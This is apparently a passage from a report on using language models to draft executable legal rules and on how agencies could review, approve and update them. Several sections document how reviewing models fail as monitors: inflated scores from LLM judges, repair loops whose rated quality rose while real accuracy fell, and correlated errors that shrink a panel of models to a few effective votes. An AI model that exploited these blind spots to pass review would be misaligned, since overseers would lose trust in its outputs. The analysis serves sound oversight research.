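| Repair | up to 3 retries if a stage averages below 90% | up to 10 rounds of writing and review |
| What counted as correct | scores and preferences of language models | benchmark labels and a regulator's decisions |
| Main result | 4.71 to 4.85 out of 5 | 90.7, 61.2 and 55.3 out of 100 |

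De Jure's reviewing model first scores section details such as titles and dates, then definitions, then rules. If a stage scores too low, the drafting model receives the scores and comments and corrects the weak parts. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring version and needs no data made by experts. The conditions are still ordinary text, as in Singhal and Breaux's records of data-breach laws.

De Jure's average has the same weakness as the GDPR pipeline's. A rule that scores 5 on seven criteria and 1 on accuracy gets 36 points out of 40, or exactly 90 per cent, and passes. Guliani and colleagues also tried a stricter version that retries whenever any criterion scores below 4. The overall score was the same (4.66), but it is also an average, so a few serious errors might barely change it.

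The larger problem is that the same model guides the repairs and gives the final scores, so a draft that satisfies it will score well even if the draft is unfaithful to the law. In a second test, another language model answered 100 questions about HIPAA using either De Jure's rules or those of an earlier system. A reviewing model chose the answers based on De Jure's rules in 73.8 per cent of comparisons when each answer drew on one rule, and in 84.0 per cent when each drew on ten. Language models produced all of these results, yet Guliani and colleagues conclude that explicit criteria can replace human annotation.

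They argue that the reviewing model isn't simply lenient, because scores fell as the laws became less neatly organized. It also rejected a defective draft of a HIPAA rule on security measures and passed the repaired one, so it can detect some defects. But it didn't flag the word "must" in the rule's label, which was there both before and after the repair, although the law says that organizations "may use any security measures" that reasonably meet the standards. A lawyer might accept the label because another part of the section does impose a duty, but a careful reviewer would at least have questioned the wording.

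Code-as-Auditor comes closer to a real test. GPT-5 wrote code for each provision, with one condition to check whether the provision applies and another to check compliance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered the checklist questions for each case, and the code used its answers to determine which articles had been violated. The correct results came from a benchmark of court cases and invented examples for the AI Act and the GDPR, and from 406 decisions by the data protection regulator for Korea.

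The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of real violations that the system finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. On the Korean cases, the system found 80 per cent of the violations and had an F1 score of 55.3, which means that only about 42 per cent of the violations it reported were real. The best of the five other methods in the study scored 43.0. Some of the errors may have come from the small model misreading the facts, so the score doesn't measure the rules alone.

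Without the repair loop, the code had syntax errors that kept it from running, so it scored zero. Results improved up to about ten rounds, but with 14 rounds the F1 score was 1.5 points lower for the AI Act, 12.7 lower for the GDPR and 16.3 lower for the Korean law. The pipeline keeps the version that the reviewing model rates highest, so the extra rounds probably didn't reduce that rating. The reviewing model seems to have given higher ratings to rules that decided real cases less accurately.

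De Jure also keeps the highest-rated version, but it had no outside labels that could have revealed such a decline. Code-as-Auditor acknowledges that its loop checks whether the code is well formed, not whether it preserves the meaning of the law.

### How far to trust a reviewing model

A reviewing model can still help find drafts that need attention. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), a software study, an expert confirmed 93 of a model's 120 verdicts on an initial specification. Automatic repair was riskier, since 5 of the 30 edits the expert checked introduced new errors.

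In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model had scored. On four measures of quality, the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. Correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a reviewer's scores could correlate perfectly with the experts' even if every one were 50 points too high.

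Language models can give scores that are far too high when they review legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the written exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the answers, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model that took the exam | Official examiners | GPT-4o |
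|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The biggest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave each of the three models 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. The examiners and GPT-4o mostly agreed about language and style. The comparison covered only three texts, and GPT-4o is an old model that newer ones may greatly outperform as reviewers. The pattern is still worrying for generated rules, which can also look right while misstating the law.

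Adding a second reviewing model helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies these figures to two hypothetical reviewers of faulty drafts.

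| Faulty drafts each reviewer accepts | Correlation | Faulty drafts both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

In this example, choosing more accurate reviewers helps more than choosing reviewers from different families. In the study itself, mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another. The claims were simple true-or-false statements, not legal rules.

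Larger panels have the same limitation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 reviewing set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat each individual reviewer. A panel can therefore be worth using, as long as the agency doesn't count each model as a separate opinion.

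Better models may not solve this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* both found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Different kinds of model can also share errors. The maker of Jev, the grading model in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, warns that it may read scope and negation literally. Ordinary language models told to watch for both repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The cause of these shared errors is unclear, but most legal exceptions depend on scope and negation.

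A panel of models may also miss a minority reading of the law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave the same exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while three reviewing models gave it between 5.5 and 6. More capable models didn't move towards the strict examiner's reading. An agency that chose the reviewing model closest to the examiners' average would tend to reject a model that moved towards that reading.

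Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking a reviewing model about a claim and its opposite separately, a check that needs no reference model. For the turbine rule, the two claims could be that the owner of a turbine in a farm of three must notify the authorities and that the owner need not. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The check can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

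### What people catch

People can find errors that a formal check can't. *AuXSpec* (2026) examined formal descriptions of what programs should do. Human review alone found nine of the 14 faulty descriptions, attempts at a proof alone found two, and both methods found three. In the nine cases that only human review found, the proofs succeeded but proved the wrong statement.

However, reviewers need to understand what they are reading. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They leaned towards approving the rules, so they did worse on the faulty ones. Those who knew formal methods were especially overconfident. The participants weren't reviewing law, and the notation was probably harder to read than a decision table.

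In *About rule languages and interoperability*, Colpaert (2026) expects legal experts to find rules easier to review in Logical English, a restricted form of English that computers can run, than in the query language SPARQL. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors lawyers catch in code, tables and example cases. If a decision table for the turbine rule omits the wind-farm exclusion, a lawyer could easily overlook the missing column. An example about a farm of three turbines would show the wrong result, and the lawyer would only have to recognize that it is wrong.

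Examples reveal only the errors they cover, so Vernie and Grabmair build their stories from cases where two versions disagree. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 write example cases directly from Canadian food law. Ten software students made 120 assessments of these cases and gave completeness one of the top two ratings in 94.2 per cent of the assessments. The students also noticed some omissions and invented content.

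In one published example, the provision requires whole-egg products to meet limits on egg solids, water and bacteria, as well as a standard in another regulation. Both models wrote cases for the limits, but neither wrote one for a product that meets the limits and fails the other standard. A reviewer who compared each line with the law could easily miss this omission, because every line is correct.

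Well-written drafts can sway experts too. Karp and colleagues report that the generated judgments at first seemed legally valid to the Polish examiners, who found the faulty reasoning only on closer reading. An agency could reduce this effect by having lawyers decide the example cases before seeing the generated results.

### How much time drafts save

The students in Hassani and colleagues' study rated the time savings highly in 91.7 per cent of their assessments, but nobody timed their work.

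Janatian, Westermann and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to Structure*, had GPT-4 turn 40 articles of Quebec's Civil Code into flowcharts of questions and legal conclusions. Four of the researchers, all with some legal education, made their own versions. In a blind comparison, they judged 60 per cent of GPT-4's drafts equal to or better than the manual versions, and 62.5 per cent of the manual versions equal to or better than GPT-4's, so the two were about even. For the eight hardest articles, they preferred the manual version for five and GPT-4's for three.

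The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it covered only fairly simple articles that didn't refer to other articles. Eleven of the 40 drafts left out part of the law's logic, and five contained invented material. But in five instances, reading GPT-4's version helped the reviewers find logical errors in their own work.

Writing a flowchart by hand took about five minutes on average, while GPT-4 took about 22 seconds. Using GPT-4 would save time overall only if a person could check and correct its draft in less than about four and a half minutes. Janatian and colleagues didn't measure how long that takes.

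## Putting generated rules into official use

A silent error in a draft takes up some of a reviewer's time. Once an agency adopts the draft, the error affects everyone whose case has the same facts, and those people may be the first to notice it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much damage one faulty rule can do. Officials designed its rules, and it did not use a language model. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but when the agency lacked fortnightly figures, the program divided the annual figure by 26.

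Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat them as having earned an unreported A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would raise a debt. They then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The scheme's averaging worked as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test against their specification. The error was in the specification, because the law gave no basis for a debt that rested only on an average. An agency that gives a language model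 its internal manual instead of the statute runs the same risk, because the generated rules may match the manual perfectly and still be unlawful.

### From draft to official rule

Governments still have to develop binding procedures for reviewing and authorizing legal code, according to SPRIND's *Law as Code*, in which Germany's federal innovation agency makes the case for such code. For generated rules, a procedure could look like this:

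1. Legal experts decide which texts and dates the rules cover, and write the questions and the possible results. Where the law is vague or leaves discretion, one possible result should be that an official decides.
2. A language model drafts the logic several times. The agency saves the prompt, the legal texts and the exact version of the model.
3. Testers run each draft on cases that lawyers have already decided, and a solver looks for cases where the drafts disagree. Lawyers settle the disagreements and write down their reasons.
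4. A named official approves one particular file after seeing the test results and the list of disputed readings.
5. The agency freezes that file and records when it released the rules and from what date the law behind them applies.
6. An amendment or a relevant court ruling sends the rules back through the earlier steps.

The official in step 4 needs the authority to interpret the law and enough time to do so. Approval based only on a test score provides little assurance, since reviewers tend to approve drafts that look right. For the turbine rule, the official would have to confirm, among other things, that a single turbine in the North Sea is exempt.

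The approval should also identify the exact file, because someone might edit it after the official signs, even if only to fix what looks like a typo. The agency can attach the signature to a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from the file. If anyone changes even one character, the file's hash will no longer match the signed one.

Step 5 needs two dates because software is often updated after the law changes. Suppose the wind-farm exclusion takes effect on 1 July, but the agency releases the new rules on 1 September. Decisions made in July and August need to be checked under the new rules. An appeal against a June decision still needs the old rules, so the agency has to keep both versions.

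Before release, an agency can run the new rules alongside its existing system for a few weeks without acting on their results, and have people examine every case where the two differ. Starting with one region would also limit the harm from an error, but two people with identical facts could then get different decisions depending on where they live.

### Amendments and regression tests

Benefits software is already hard to keep up to date. A state official told the Georgetown team that updating the code in old systems was "a scramble", and Digital Government Hub lists easier updates among the hoped-for advantages of generated rules. The obvious shortcut is to give the model the amended law and have it rewrite the whole rule set.

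The trouble is that the model then rewrites the provisions that the legislature left alone, and each of them can come out differently. Suppose a rule set has 200 rules, an amendment affects one, and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of changing its results when the model rewrites it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one untouched rule changes is:

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.86

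A *regression test* reruns old cases after a change to check that results that should stay the same still do. In the table, a model has rewritten the turbine rule to add the wind-farm exclusion but has lost the North Sea exclusion.

| Turbine with a 3-metre rotor that generates electricity | Before the amendment | Correct result afterwards | Regenerated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone on land | duty to notify | duty to notify | duty to notify |
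| in a farm of three on land | duty to notify | general rules only | general rules only |
| alone in the North Sea | general rules only | general rules only | duty to notify |

A tester who tried only the farm of three would think the update had worked. The third case reveals the error because its result changed even though nobody had amended that part of the law.

A solver can make the check more thorough by listing edge cases where the old and new versions differ, and each difference should trace back to the amendment. This comparison won't find mistakes that were already in the old version, so the agency also needs test cases based on the law itself.

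When the legislature amends a law, having the model edit only the affected rule is safer than regenerating everything, and a reviewer can then read the few lines that changed. But even a short amendment can change the results of rules whose text stays the same. If the legislature changes the definition of a wind farm, for example, every rule that uses the term may give different results. The agency should therefore run all the tests even after a small edit.

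Somebody also has to update the tests' expected results after an amendment. If a test fails and they save the new result as correct without checking it, they may build an error into the test. Lawyers can avoid this by listing which results should change before they see the new executable rules.

### Whether the text or the code prevails

If the code and the statute give different results, the agency needs to know which one to follow. In Austria, a parliamentary resolution asks the government for a report on publishing laws as text and code in parallel. The text would remain binding, according to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026). The German digital ministry also describes the code as existing alongside the text, according to Schmid's slides for a federal-state planning council, *Law as Code* (2026).

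Making the code binding would remove the conflict, but it would also turn coding mistakes into law. If the binding code for the turbine rule left out the North Sea exclusion, owners of turbines there would have a legal duty to notify, even though the legislature had decided otherwise. Making both versions binding would leave courts to choose between them whenever they differ. Giving priority to the text seems the best of the three options, because the legislature debated the text and people without programming skills can read it.

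Even so, the code may prevail in practice, because if every office uses the same program, its reading applies to everyone until somebody challenges it. SPRIND describes providing legal code as a formal task that neither changes the law nor decides individual cases. That is true when the text has only one reasonable reading. Otherwise, whoever writes the code has to choose a reading, for example by deciding whether old wind farms count, and this choice affects real cases even if a court could later overturn it.

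### Contesting a coded reading

Someone who disagrees with an automated decision may dispute the facts or the rule. A factual error, such as the wrong rotor size for a wind turbine, is easier to correct than the way a question simplifies the law. Suppose an owner has two turbines next to a neighbour's single one. The program asks whether her turbines belong to a farm of three or more, and she can answer only yes or no. If she thinks the law treats the two owners separately, she needs a person to consider her argument.

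Her decision letter should therefore contain the answers the program used, the row of the decision table that produced the result, the article that row is based on and the version of the rules. She or her lawyer can then compare the row with the article. Publishing the rules would help other people do the same, but according to Digital Government Hub, no US government agency releases its benefits eligibility code as open source.

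An official who handles a complaint about a decision made by the code must be able to depart from the code, because rerunning the same program on the same answers would give the same result. If the complaint succeeds, the agency should also correct the rule and search its records for other people with the same facts. In Australia, tribunal rulings against income averaging in 2017 settled individual cases, but the scheme continued for about two more years.

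Under the GDPR, a law that permits fully automated decisions with significant effects must include suitable safeguards for the people affected. The Austrian resolution calls for traceable algorithms and effective remedies against automated decisions. According to News.at, the Green party had wanted a full strategy, including statutory protection against such decisions, but the committee rejected its motion in favour of a report.

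### How the EU's AI Act treats generated rules

The AI Act regulates only software that meets its definition of an AI system. Such a system "infers", from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as decisions. Recital 12, part of the act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A system that runs rules drafted by a language model and approved by an official is not clearly inside or outside the definition.

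The argument for including them starts from the word "solely". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also support it, because they consider how a system was built as well as how it works in use. The Commission excludes basic data processing if it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". A language model is produced by machine learning, so a program that it wrote arguably does not qualify for this exclusion, even if the program is a plain decision table.

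The opposing argument is that the language model does the inferring, and the agency doesn't use it to decide cases. The Commission's examples of machine learning include a spam filter, which keeps applying patterns it learned from labelled emails, whereas an approved decision table contains only conditions that people can read and change. Counting AI help with the drafting would also stretch the definition to cover an ordinary payroll program whenever its programmer used a coding assistant.

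The second argument is more convincing when lawyers chose the interface, settled the disputed readings and checked every condition. It is weaker when an official approved a long program without understanding it, because people can then hardly claim to have defined the rules. The guidelines don't cover this situation. They also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

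The act can cover rules written entirely by people. The Commission counts some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts as AI, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis. A Prolog version of the turbine rule might therefore qualify even though a fixed table with the same contents might not. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticized a draft of the guidelines for magnifying the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) made a similar complaint.

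The strictest requirements for permitted uses of AI apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A generated rule for food aid could be high-risk if it counts as AI at all, while the turbine rule probably would not be. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so having a person review each decision wouldn't change it.

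An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems in service before August 2026 into compliance. The draft dates from May, before the amendment took effect. An agency planning a new benefits system now would be unwise to rely on this longer deadline.

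### Government programmes

Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that Germany's federal and state digital ministers have approved a three-year "Law as Code" test, due to start in early 2027. Federal, state and local authorities will take part. They plan a shared workspace for modelling legal rules, a central coordination office and training for people who draft and apply laws. Human officials will still decide cases that require discretion.

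One method under consideration is *Rulemapping*, in which people turn a provision into a visual decision tree. Schmid's slides mention AI tools that support this work and list "agentic AI" among the alternative methods the ministry wants to examine. The slides don't specify which models the tools use or how much of the logic those models write.

In June 2026 the ministry separately sought software for lawmaking. Its tender notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2026), offers contracts worth up to €4 million over 48 months to up to three suppliers. The suppliers may also provide training and *legal engineering*, the work of turning provisions into structured rules. Suppliers' staff could therefore help choose between readings of the law, which makes approval by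 a public official more important.

| Programme | Stage | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| German "Law as Code" trial | three years from early 2027 | AI tools may support the mapping of rules |
| ReBasE, building permits in Thuringia | running since October 2025 | combines rule logic with AI of an unspecified kind |
| German tender for lawmaking software | notice published in June 2026 | the notice doesn't mention language models |
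| Austrian report on law as code | vote scheduled for 15 October 2026 | none announced |
| Georgetown's US benefits experiments | finished in February 2025 | language models wrote rules, but not for official use |

ReBasE has successfully checked several dozen building applications, according to ministry figures that Hesse cites. This is weak evidence of accuracy without the number of wrong results or a description of how officials checked the results. The national trial will draw on the experience from ReBasE's two test districts.

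In a pilot from 2022 to 2024, Austria's Federal Chancellery and the University of Vienna tried to automate parts of an EU regulation on digital access to public services. The OECD's list of AI projects now marks the pilot as inactive. The new resolution sets no deadline for the government's report. News.at mentions projects that began before today's language models, such as New Zealand's SmartStart for parents and France's OpenFisca for taxes and benefits.

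### The case for official code, and the objections

Each agency and software company now translates the same law for itself, and their versions can differ. Official code would give them a common reference and save them from repeating the same work, which matters to understaffed administrations. SPRIND adds the newer argument that people and agencies will use AI to apply the law anyway, so the state should supply the legal logic instead of leaving the interpretation to whatever model they use.

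Writing the code while the law is still a draft could improve the law. A programmer coding the US rule for home sales would have asked how many days "2 years" means, and the drafters could have put the number in the statute.

The same pressure for precision can also do harm. Schmid's slides describe legal provisions as essentially algorithms, which fits a benefit formula much better than a test of "good character". A legislature could replace that test with a list of disqualifying convictions. The list would be easier to code and its outcomes easier to predict, but officials could no longer weigh an old conviction against a blameless life since. Germany and Austria intend to keep discretionary cases with people, which protects existing discretion but doesn't stop drafters from removing it in future laws.

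Mistakes in a common reference also spread to every agency that uses it. When two agencies use separate software, a person who gets different answers from them may discover that one is wrong. If both use official code that contains an error, they give the same wrong answer, and there is no discrepancy to notice. Keeping a second, independently written version would restore part of this check.
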